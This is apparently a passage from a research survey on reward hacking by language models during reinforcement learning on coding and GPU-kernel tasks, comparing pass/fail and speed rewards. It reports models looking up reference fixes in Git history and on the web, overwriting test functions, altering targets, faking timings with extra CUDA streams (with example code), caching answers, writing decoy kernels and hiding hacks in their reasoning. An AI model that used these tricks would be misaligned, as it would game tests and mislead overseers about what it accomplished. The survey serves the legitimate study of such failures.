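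Several groups caught their models looking for existing solutions in early training runs. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents used Git history to find the commit with the reference solution. The developers then disabled Git commands and hid the history. In pilot runs for *One to More, More to One* (2026), agents listed every commit, connected to the original project's server and searched public code-hosting sites. In *Maco-RL*, one model copied an implementation from a leftover build folder, and another recovered code from a parallel source directory.

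*MiMo-V2.6* gives the most detail on how agents used the network to find solutions. One task was to fix a fault in an old version of pytest, and the agent installed version 5.4.3 and read the repaired code. On other tasks, agents downloaded the current source file, cloned the newest version of the project, or read the change history of the bug report. Xiaomi blocked these methods, then had a separate agent look for more, and repeated this until that agent found no working exploit. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run, but the environment had been heavily repaired by then and confirmed hacks had their reward set to zero.

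These reports all describe behaviour that appeared in ordinary training work, with no mention of teaching it to the model. The Qwen team trained one version of Qwen-Turbo without monitoring for shortcuts and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real repair tasks. The model passed after a suspicious search for information in 41.4% of attempts and without one in another 36.5%, so more than half of its passes were suspect. During this training, the pass rate could keep rising while the rate of clean passes fell, as one would expect if the reward treats both kinds of pass alike.

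### Searching for fixes that aren't there

Gui tested whether models look for a known fix even when the environment contains none. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later commits from the repositories, and nine models attempted each task three times without internet access. The models could read files but not change them, so the experiment measures attempts to find an answer and can't produce a successful hack.

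Nearly every model tried to find an existing fix. They looked for later commits on other branches, searched Git's raw storage for commits that no branch pointed to, and searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source. On a Linux task about a timing fault, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognised "a benchmark setup" and reasoned that the fix might still be in the stored history. No model tried this on two very easy tasks, one of which was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice.

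On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash searched for the answer in nine, and Kimi-K2.7-Code in only one. Kimi's one case was a build failure, and Gui regards searching the installed packages as ordinary engineering for that kind of task. A task counts if the model searched in any of its three runs, so the rates per attempt would be lower. Some of the commands on Gui's list, such as those that list installed libraries, could also be innocent in other tasks.

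Gui argues that the searching is a "learned shortcut" acquired in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment involved no training, so it can't establish this, but the training reports make it plausible. MiMo-V2.6-Flash also searched for fixes in Gui's tests, even though its final training run had a low rate of confirmed hacks. The model may have learned the habit before that run, or Xiaomi may not have counted such searches as confirmed hacks.

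### Cursor's two harnesses

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how much access to known fixes raises benchmark scores. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) compares the company's standard harness with a strict one. The strict harness replaces the repository's history with a single commit while the agent works, and blocks internet access except to approved sites for downloading packages. The benchmarks are pass/fail, like the rewards in repair training.

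| Model and benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max), SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max), SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max), SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

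Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. Jain concludes that newer, more capable models hack far more than older ones, though GPT models generally had smaller gaps.

Jain also had an automated auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro under the standard harness. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% of them and in the Git history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

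The 63% of passes in which the model looked up the fix account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor sealed off the answers. If the strict harness changed nothing else, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. The share of passes that use a hack can therefore be several times larger than the share that depends on one.

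The 14-point fall could overstate the effect of hacking, because the strict harness blocks documentation and so may also obstruct honest work. It could also understate the effect, because the harness still lets agents download packages, and agents in Xiaomi's training had found fixes by installing a newer release. Jain also saw more hacking attempts after telling the model to keep working without stopping.

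Gui's results for the same model look very different. Across all 20 tasks, Opus 4.8 showed only one behaviour on Gui's list, the package search on the build-failure task, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's audit makes that conclusion hard to accept. The sealed environment alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gui also counted failed attempts to reach the internet. The two studies also used different tasks, prompts and permissions, and any of these could be the cause.

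### From cases to rates

The same model can hack at very different rates in different training environments. Anthropic ran a classifier on its models' work in two environments, and it flagged 54% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work in one and 4% in the other. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 15% and 2%. Anthropic doesn't state how many of the flagged attempts passed, so these are not rates of rewarded hacks.

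The measured hack rate also depends on the detection method. On a set of difficult problems chosen because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to hack them, that model's hack rate was 44% according to the classifier and 23% according to hidden tests. Opus 4's rate was 9% according to the classifier and 13% according to hidden tests.

Case reports are a biased sample. Developers can describe only the hacks they have noticed, and many of the examples come from pilot runs before the developer fixed the environment. Others come from tasks that researchers chose for their difficulty. Benchmarks such as EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench avoid part of this problem by giving many models the same tasks, though they test finished models rather than models in training.

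These cases show that pass/fail rewards can fail in several ways, including some that models found during training without help. They don't rule out the weak version of the claim, that adding a speed term makes hacking more common, because none of these developers reports training the same model on the same tasks with a speed reward.

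## Training experiments with pass/fail rewards

The most important figures for judging a reward are how often the model hacked before training and how often it would have hacked with the flaw closed, but case reports seldom include them. Several research groups have measured one or both by deliberately leaving a flaw in a test harness, training a model on the resulting pass/fail reward, and counting the hacks. Unless noted otherwise, the rates below are shares of all answers, including failed ones. Most of these rewards also include a small bonus for correct formatting or for code that compiles, which a hack can receive as easily as an honest answer.

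### From one answer in a thousand to four in five

The environment released with *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) gives the cleanest before-and-after comparison. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the tasks were medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The harness defined `run_tests()`, ran the model's code, and then called `run_tests()`, so if the model's code defined a function with the same name, it replaced the real one. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it.

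Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of training, it hacked in 79% on average across three runs, and in every run it found the hack within about 100 steps. In three more runs with the same model and problems but with the flaw fixed, the hack rate stayed at about zero, so the flaw and the reward for exploiting it caused the hacking.

The 79% includes only answers that would have failed the real tests. In another 14%, the model solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function, so it tampered with the tests in about 93% of its answers. Before training, the model could solve roughly 12% of the test problems. The reward did not discourage tampering on problems the model could solve.

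The starting hacking rate of 0.09% is uncertain because it may rest on a single case. The evaluation took ten answers to each of 113 problems, and one answer in 1,130 is 0.09%. If so, the true rate could plausibly have been from 0.002% to 0.5%. At 0.09%, with 256 answers per training step, a hacking attempt would appear about once every four steps. Attempts this rare fit the slow start that the Price equation predicts, but they are still frequent enough for training to find the hack.

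Small changes to the prompt may also affect the hack rate. When the prompt explained that `run_tests()` checks assertions and raises an error if one fails, the final rate was only about 21%. The researchers tried this version once, so the difference could be due to chance.

### When honest solutions are scarce

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) adapted the LeetCode environment for two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They chose models from before reinforcement learning on automatic rewards became standard, so that any hacking would come from their own training runs. The models could rewrite the test function, but no prompt suggested doing so.

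The table compares models trained with the flaw open to models trained with it closed. Wu and Tang measured all hack rates with the flaw open at test time and all solution rates with it closed.

| Model | Training | Hack rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Flaw closed | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Flaw open | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Flaw closed | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Flaw open | 78.9% | 1.9% |

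The hack replaced honest problem-solving almost completely. Training with the flaw in place also left Phi-4-mini worse at HumanEval, a separate set of simpler programming problems. It solved 57.3% of them, compared with 68.2% after training with the flaw fixed.

In the first ten training steps, both models often rewrote the test function, but their own solutions failed the assertions they put in it. By about step 10 they had largely stopped rewriting it, and they spent roughly the next 15 steps trying to solve the problems. Then they began rewriting the function again, using print statements that reported success without checking anything. The same pattern appeared for each model with five random seeds, the numbers that set a run's chance events, such as which answers the model happens to produce.

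Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the models may not have been trying to cheat. Programmers often add tests to their code, and a test that the programmer's own solution fails is a poor way to cheat. Adding tests still put a redefined `run_tests()` into many answers, so the models needed only a small change to reach a version that always passed.

Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of rewards for honest solutions. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which training can reinforce only hacks on tasks the model can't solve.

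In a second test, Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step. They tried limits from 50 down to 10, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. This is weaker evidence than the result with easier problems, because the limit applied only to honest passes, whereas a pass/fail reward normally treats honest passes and hacks equally. The limit would probably have increased hacking however difficult the tasks were.

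### Hacks that are hard to find and reuse

Other researchers tried to produce hacking in this way and largely failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw. EleutherAI gave each kind its own vulnerable test program and used a secure one to check whether a pass was real. Some hacks were trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, while others were difficult for the best open models of the time. Each problem description contained a hint, disguised as a specification or an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

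EleutherAI trained mainly Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and tried many variations, including a second attempt after feedback and different mixtures of flaws. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the rewards from the vulnerable and secure tests grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. This gap overstates the hacking, because some of it came from programs that didn't hack but had bugs the vulnerable tests missed.

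The number of flaws probably explains much of the difference from the LeetCode result. Replacing `run_tests()` works on every LeetCode problem, so each success reinforces a hack that the model can use on all the others. If EleutherAI's flaws were evenly distributed, each would appear in only about 29 problems, and a hack learned on those would get no reward on the rest. The model would have to learn many separate hacks or a general habit of looking for flaws.

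EleutherAI suspects that the choice of model also mattered. It fine-tuned several models on example answers containing 13 kinds of hack, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to hack, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the new hacks. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in under 5%.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI studied a model's earliest hacks. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of hacking and sampled its answers to problems with other kinds of flaws. The hack rate rose from about 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of the hacks had reasoning without words such as "exploit" or "cheat", and the hacks looked accidental. That share later fell to 16.7%. The hacks that appeared late were generally more complicated.

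This training had the model imitate examples, so it doesn't show what a pass/fail reward would have done. It does suggest which hacks a model might find first under such a reward. If a flaw is easy to trigger by accident, reinforcement can begin before the model has any tendency to look for flaws, but the model may never find a flaw that takes several deliberate steps to trigger.

### A few bad examples

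Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues, shows how much a model's earlier training matters. In each task, the model must write an expression that uses every given number once and equals a target. It receives a solution file and a test file and must return both, so it can easily change either one. The prompt doesn't describe a hack, but it does say that only a passing test earns the reward.

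Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with this reward alone. Six learned to solve more puzzles and did not learn to hack. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, did learn to hack. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tried several expressions, settled on one that equals 175, and changed the target to 175. Its final hack rate was about 60%.

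The researchers then fine-tuned models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the tests, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. These hacks stayed in the data because they passed the tests, and the pass/fail reward would later reward them for the same reason.

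| Model | Reward training alone | After fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No hacking learned | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No hacking learned | 80–90% at its peak during training |
| Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B | No hacking learned | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No hacking learned | Near zero |

Fine-tuning alone left the hack rates near zero, and reinforcement learning then raised them. To check whether the bad examples were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The bad examples also influenced which hack the model used. After fine-tuning on data that included them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test function to return True. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without any examples, had changed the target instead.

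The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In a further test, the researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking started earlier in all three small models when the proportion was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80% at every level, even at 5%, which is only 100 examples. Its hack rate had stayed under 20% with the larger dataset, which contained nearly twice as many bad examples. The two datasets also differ in total size, so the comparison isn't exact.

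Good examples may also protect a model. Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% after fine-tuning on examples that included 5% hacks, compared with 60% without fine-tuning. The other 95% of the examples showed it how to solve the puzzles, which would have given it another way to earn the reward.

The hacking carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, with a few tests visible and the rest hidden, and counted hacks as a share of solutions that passed the visible tests. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. On LeetCode problems it reached 14%. These rates are rougher than the ones for the puzzles, because a second model decided which solutions were hacks and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. The models had learned to change the test files in training, but on HumanEval they hard-coded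 the visible answers instead.

### Telling the model about the hack

In its production experiment, Anthropic gave the model this knowledge more directly, through synthetic documents about the hacks, before reinforcement learning in real coding environments. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find the hacks without documents or prompts.

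In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. They used programming-contest problems and did not block the early exit, the always-equal object or the altered test report. They trained four models on about 70,000 documents describing these hacks, then ran reinforcement learning twice on each model without mentioning the hacks in the prompt.

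Both Olmo models, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, learned to hack in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS-20B nor GPT-OSS-120B did in either run. Besides differing in design, the Olmo models had not yet had the later stages of training that make a model follow instructions, while OpenAI had already finished training the GPT-OSS models. OpenAI's training may have made the hacks less likely or the documents less influential.

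The documents mainly made the hacks possible rather than common. Before reinforcement learning, when the prompt gave no hints, models trained on the documents hacked at a very low rate and the original models never did. Even that small increase can matter, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen hacks that the model sometimes tries.

Describing the hacks in the prompt produced hacking more widely. Golechha and colleagues told the models about the hacks and asked them not to use them, and all four learned to hack under most settings of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Hu and colleagues tried five such prompts, ranging from a request to hack to a prohibition, on their four models. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. The pass rate in the ordinary harness rose while the rate in the stricter one stayed near zero, so few of the passing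 programs can have been real solutions.

Hu and colleagues also found that reading a model's reasoning can be a poor way to catch these hacks. Among the models taught through documents, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B hid or disguised the hack in their written reasoning nearly every time they used one, and the two Qwen models did so about 30% of the time.

Even larger models don't always need to be told about hacks beforehand to find them. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a varied set of hackable coding environments without telling them about any hack. They arranged the environments in a curriculum that encouraged exploration, and both models found their first hacks fairly easily. In one environment, they had varied the tests so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. They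 replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always exited with code 0.

Kimi K2.5 never found a hack in SWE-Fixer, a set of software-repair tasks, although GPT-OSS-120B did. Yudelson and Ivanov note that Kimi was less inclined to hack at the start and that they had trouble finding good training settings for it. Its failure therefore doesn't show that it couldn't find the hack or that the environment was secure.

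### Runs that differ by chance

Training can also give different results when the model, flaw and reward are the same. One person who reran the released LeetCode code, with the flaw exploitable and no countermeasures, reported almost no hacking. The developers asked for the training files, but no public explanation followed. Another person reported that the environment worked, but that run used some answers from a model that had already learned to hack, so it didn't test whether a model without that training would find the flaw.

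If the published starting rate is right, bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the failed rerun. At 0.09%, the 51,200 answers in a full run would include about 46 hacking attempts even if training never made them more common. If the true starting rate was near the bottom of its plausible range, a run might include only one. A difference in software or settings could also explain the result.

Chance had a clearer effect when the LeetCode researchers used an imperfect detector to penalise hacks. In one version, the detector was wrong 10% of the time. A hack then earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, only slightly more than the 0.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer. Hacking emerged in only one of three runs. The hack rate averaged 15% across the three, so if the other two stayed near zero, that run reached about 45%.

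Wu and Tang's five seeds gave more consistent results, perhaps because their models were rewriting the test function from the first step, which often brought them close enough to a hack that they didn't need luck to find one. Results can also depend on when training stops, as well as on the seed. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, one Olmo run learned to hack and then stopped. In several longer runs, the reward collapsed to almost nothing before the model learned to hack again, more firmly.

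### The range of hack rates

When pass/fail rewards had a flaw that models could exploit, the share of answers that exploited it by the end of training ranged from about zero to 99.9%. The range is nearly as wide for a single model under different conditions.

| Model | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Easy and medium problems | No return to hacking |
| Phi-4-mini | Medium and hard problems | 99.9% |
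| Qwen3-8B | 26 kinds of flaw with disguised hints | Very slow learning, if any |
| Qwen3-8B | Countdown-Code, no fine-tuning | No hacking learned |
| Qwen3-8B | Countdown-Code, 1.2% bad examples | 80–90% at its peak |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contest problems, documents about the hacks | No hacking in two runs |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contest problems, hacks described in the prompt | Learned to hack, but not consistently |
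| GPT-OSS-120B | Varied environments with a curriculum | Learned to hack reliably |

The highest hacking rates don't predict what would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers wanted to study hacking and often adjusted their experiments until it appeared. Golechha and colleagues moved to harder problems, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only about 5% of the time, and encouraged their models to explore more. The LeetCode researchers also needed problems hard enough to produce hacking in a reasonable number of steps. Most of the models were small, and some of the flaws were blatant. Xiaomi's rate of under 2% suggests that a developer who keeps fixing flaws can do far better.

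Low hack rates are no more typical of pass/fail rewards than high ones. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate stayed near zero in one case and reached 96.3% in another, with the same pass/fail reward. The difference came from fewer than 200 examples in its earlier training. Pass/fail rewards have therefore already produced the full range of hack rates that a speed reward could show, so a high rate alone is not evidence against the speed term.

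## Training runs with speed rewards

In training runs with speed rewards, the kind of hack is more informative than the hack rate. A model rewarded for fast GPU kernels can cheat the timer or the correctness check, or break the rule that it must write its own kernel instead of calling PyTorch's ready-made routines. A pass/fail reward on the same task would remove only the timer, so timer hacks are the ones that clearly come from rewarding speed.

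### Hiding work from the clock

The best-documented timing hack comes from *CUDA-L1*, which trained a model on KernelBench with speedup as the reward. The hack exploits the way graphics processors queue work in what are called streams. A program adds work to a stream and continues without waiting for the result. Work on one stream runs in order, but different streams can run at the same time.

KernelBench's harness timed a kernel roughly like this:

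```python
start.record()             # time stamp on the main stream
output = candidate(x)      # run the model's code
end.record()               # time stamp on the main stream
torch.cuda.synchronize()   # wait for all streams
```

The hack moves the computation to a stream of its own:

```python
extra = torch.cuda.Stream()

def candidate(x):
    with torch.cuda.stream(extra):
        return kernel(x)
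```

The timing then goes wrong in these steps:

1. The harness puts the start stamp on the main stream.
2. The model's code puts the computation on the extra stream and returns immediately.
3. The harness puts the end stamp on the main stream. No work lies between the two stamps, so the processor records both almost at once.
4. The last line waits for every stream. The computation finishes during this wait, after the timed interval has ended.
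5. The harness compares the finished output with the reference's and finds it correct.

For example, a kernel might take 10 milliseconds, the same as the reference, but if the two timestamps are only 0.2 milliseconds apart, it would be scored as 50 times faster. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels in real AI software, describes the same trick and notes that the timer then measures little more than the time it takes to launch the work.

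Better correctness tests can't catch this hack, because the output is right. A pass/fail reward wouldn't encourage it, because the same kernel would also score 1 on the main stream. Extra streams are a legitimate way to run independent calculations side by side, so the model may have first used one for that purpose and received a large reward by accident.

In *CUDA-L1*, 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%) used this loophole, which produced a false overall speedup of 18x. After repairs to the harness, the run's final average was 3.12x. If 18x is the average over all 250 kernels, and the other 168 already averaged 3.12x, then the 82 hacked kernels averaged about 48x.

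As noted earlier, the 32.8% is probably a share of tasks, and *CUDA-L1* counts one kernel per task in its results. If that kernel was the fastest one the model had produced for the task, the selection would strongly favour hacks. Suppose the model made 16 independent attempts at each task and every hack was faster than every legitimate kernel. If only 2.5% of attempts were hacks, the fastest kernel would be a hack in 32.8% of tasks. With 100 attempts per task, 0.4% would be enough.

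The training method may also have helped the hack spread. Each prompt showed the model two earlier kernels with their speedups and asked it to work out why one performed better. Kernels with higher scores were more likely to be picked as examples, so one with a fake speedup had a good chance of being shown in later prompts. Most speed-reward runs don't do this. A pass/fail reward couldn't have favoured the hack this way, because all passing kernels would have had the same score. Dai and colleagues also note that *CUDA-L1* trained and tested on the same tasks, so the rate may not carry over to tasks the model hasn't practised.

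GitHub users noticed another timing hack, which is not among the 82. The model's code returned an object that stood in for the resulting matrix but only stored the two matrices to be multiplied. The multiplication ran when the correctness check first read the object, after the timer had stopped. In the published example, the delayed code called PyTorch's own matrix multiplication, so the model had also avoided writing a kernel. Under a pass/fail reward, it could have called that routine directly and would have had no reason to delay it. Because the developers missed this hack, their count probably understates how much the model hacked.

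### Doing less of the work

Other hacks in *CUDA-L1* reduced the work instead of hiding it. Each KernelBench task fixes the problem sizes, such as the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. The model learned to write code that shrank these sizes, which reduced the running time and raised the measured speedup. This is mainly a failure of the gate, which should have rejected code that didn't solve the full-sized problem.

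The model also wrote code that saved each result under the memory address of its input. Programs reuse memory, so a new input can have the same address as an earlier one. When that happened, the code returned the earlier result without computing anything. This result was wrong for the new input, but the gate accepted any output whose errors were below a threshold, and in a few cases the earlier result was close enough to pass.

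This is most likely to happen when a task's output hardly depends on its input, such as when the task is to average a very large set of random numbers. Dai and colleagues removed such tasks from their training set by checking that different inputs gave clearly different outputs.

Baronio and colleagues found a related flaw in KernelBench's harness, which ran the reference just before the model's kernel, so the kernel's output could land in memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of its output could then pass because the rest was already correct. They fixed this by running the model's kernel first, but they don't report how often the model had benefited from the flaw.

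As with the empty ReLU kernel, a pass/fail gate would accept all of this code, but a model that can write the whole kernel would earn no extra reward by submitting it instead. A model that can get only half of the kernel right would gain from submitting this code under either reward.

### Leaving the work to PyTorch

Most of the other reported hacks avoid writing a useful kernel. Baronio and colleagues saw this often in early experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Sometimes the model copied the PyTorch reference. Sometimes it put a faulty kernel inside a try-except statement that ran PyTorch code if the kernel raised an error. It also sometimes wrote a kernel and then redefined the required class as an empty copy of the reference class, so the harness ran the reference.

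All these tricks give the right answer at about the reference's speed. The reward was 0.3 for correct code plus the speedup, so a copy of the reference earned about 1.3. Baronio and colleagues attribute the hacks to a weak model getting almost no reward any other way. That would be equally true under a pass/fail reward.

The speed term may have increased the incentive to copy, though. The researchers later trained QwQ-32B, a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, and called the result Kevin. On 100 new tasks, 46% of Kevin's attempts were correct, and the average speedup was 0.40 with failures counted as zero. Correct attempts therefore averaged about 0.87, even though only the fastest of up to eight kernels counted in each attempt. Honest work at that speed gets a reward of 1.17, compared with 1.3 for a copy. The same calculation gives 1.03 for QwQ-32B before training. Without rules against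 it, copying would have received a higher reward than typical honest work both before and after training, whereas a pass/fail reward would have been the same for both.

Baronio and colleagues switched to the larger model partly to reduce hacking, but some hacking continued. On tasks that combine several operations, the 32B model wrote kernels for those that need little compute, such as ReLU, and left the compute-heavy one, often a convolution, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. They had also tried rewarding code just for compiling or running, but the model then focused on those intermediate goals, for example by writing kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers.

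None of the hacks that Baronio and colleagues describe involves the clock, and Kevin's scores suggest that it rarely or never used a timing hack. Its average speedup was only 1.10, counting the best of 16 attempts at each task. A single fake speedup of 48 among the 100 tasks would have added 0.48 to that average. Kevin trained on tasks from the same benchmark as *CUDA-L1*, and the repairs they list don't include one for extra streams. Kevin may never have found that loophole.

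### Decoy kernels

Tehrani and colleagues trained a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to write kernels in Triton, a language for programming graphics processors. They identified six types of hack:

| Type | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's existing routine |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a custom kernel |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones |
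| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards its result |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel and never calls it |

All six types evade the requirement to write a useful kernel, and none interferes with the timing. Several run slower as a result, because copying a result or adding zeros to it takes longer than returning it. These extra kernels make sense only as a way to appear to follow the rule. Some of the other types could be honest mistakes, since a programmer can easily forget to call a function.

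The form of the reward helps explain why the model didn't concentrate on speed. Running twice as fast as the baseline raises a correct kernel's reward only from about 0.55 to about 0.77. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel for only 43.7% of the test problems in one attempt. On the rest, the model could gain the most reward by producing any correct output, which is easy to do by calling PyTorch. Tehrani and colleagues say that the reward was not strongly optimised for speed.

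Their detectors were also better suited to decoys than to timing hacks. One was a program that checked whether the code referred to a custom kernel from its starting point, and a kernel on an extra stream would pass that check. The other was a second model that looked for known types of hack, although it could also flag unfamiliar ones. The lack of timing hacks on their list is therefore only moderate evidence that the trained model produced none.

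Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *iCoder-27B*, come close to testing the same task without a speed term in the reward. They had an AI agent run most of the development of a model that writes GPU kernels and hardware designs. The agent's first kernel reward required correct output and the presence of a Triton kernel. The model soon produced decoys like those of GPT-5. It wrapped PyTorch calls in a nominal Triton kernel, or launched an identity kernel that copied its input to the output. As described, this reward did not include speed, so the decoys can't have depended on a speed term in it. However, an earlier stage of training had already favoured faster kernels, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing speed from the reward.

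The agent then gave detected hacks a reward of zero, but a ban on PyTorch in every task was too strict. Some tasks require the whole computation to be in Triton, but KernelBench allows solutions that replace only part of the reference, so the ban rejected valid kernels with real speedups. Baronio and colleagues had deliberately imposed such a ban on KernelBench. The same code can therefore count as a hack in one training run and a good answer in another, which makes hacks of this kind especially hard to compare across runs.

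The hardware designs in the same project had a pass/fail reward, and the test harness for them was also faulty. At first it counted a run as a success if no failure message appeared, so a run that ended before finishing its checks earned the reward. This resembles the premature exit from Python tests, but Yang and colleagues describe it as a harness mistake and don't report that the model learned to exploit it.

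### Speed rewards for ordinary programs

GPU timing is unusually awkward, so the same problems may not appear elsewhere. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast solutions to programming exercises. They measured speed by counting the instructions the processor executed, rather than by timing the programs. Among the correct answers to a problem, the slowest earned a reward of 1 and the fastest earned up to 2.

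The model still found a way to cheat the measurement. The harness ran each program several times and averaged the instruction counts. The model added Python's `lru_cache`, which stores a function's earlier answers and returns them when the same input comes up again. After the first run, the program only had to look up its answer. Caching is a normal programming technique, but here it lowered the average without making the underlying algorithm any faster. Counting instructions was therefore open to the same kind of hack as timing the program.

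The model also got past the correctness gate by writing tables of answers. One program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, contained the first 31 values and did no calculation. Feng and colleagues attribute these tables to the limited range of their tests. The programs failed on new inputs and sometimes gave wrong answers. The hard-coding by Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that a pass/fail reward would also have rewarded tables, but a speed reward favors them more because they are fast.

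Some of the damage in this run did not appear to come from deliberate hacking. When Feng and colleagues used GRPO, correctness declined later in training. It held up better with a method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards. They suggest that this division magnifies errors in the efficiency scores. Rounding those scores made GRPO much more stable, which fits that explanation.

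*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is more useful here because it compares the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on competitive-programming problems with and without a reward for speed. Both versions of the reward used the same improved set of tests. The last column counts a solution only if it was correct and at least as fast as the median human solution.

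| Reward | Correct | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Average running time, linear scale | 43.1% | 21.7% |
| Average running time, logarithmic scale | 42.5% | 21.2% |
| Best ranking against human programs | About 47% | 31.3% |

A simple reward for shorter running time lowered correctness by about four percentage points and made the code almost no faster. A better-designed speed reward made the code much faster without lowering correctness. Neither result looks like wholesale cheating of the correctness tests, because Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini almost stopped solving problems once it had learned to hack its tests. The four-point drop could reflect some hacking of the correctness tests, but it could equally come from the model taking more risks to write fast code. These figures can't rule out a timing hack that leaves the output correct.

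Most of the problems Chambon and colleagues describe came from noise. When they reran unchanged programs on the machines used for training, each program's ranking against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They had to move the tests to a separate cluster of processors that ran each program in isolation. They also warn that a poorly designed reward can favor programs that are fast but wrong, which a correctness gate is meant to prevent.

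### How much of the hacking is due to timing

The table below lists the hacks by the part they attack. "Clock" includes any measurement of speed, such as an instruction count.

| Hack | Reported by | Part attacked | Would pass/fail also reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on an extra stream | *CUDA-L1* | Clock | No advantage over honest work |
| Work delayed until after timing | *CUDA-L1* | Clock | No advantage over honest work |
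| Answers remembered between timed runs | Feng and colleagues | Clock | No advantage over honest work |
| Smaller problem sizes | *CUDA-L1* | Gate | Useful only if the full task is too hard |
| Old result for a new input | *CUDA-L1* | Gate | Useful only if the full task is too hard |
| Tables of answers | Feng and colleagues | Gate | Yes |
| Copying, inheriting or falling back on the reference, or replacing only its cheap parts | Baronio and colleagues | Own-kernel rule | Yes |
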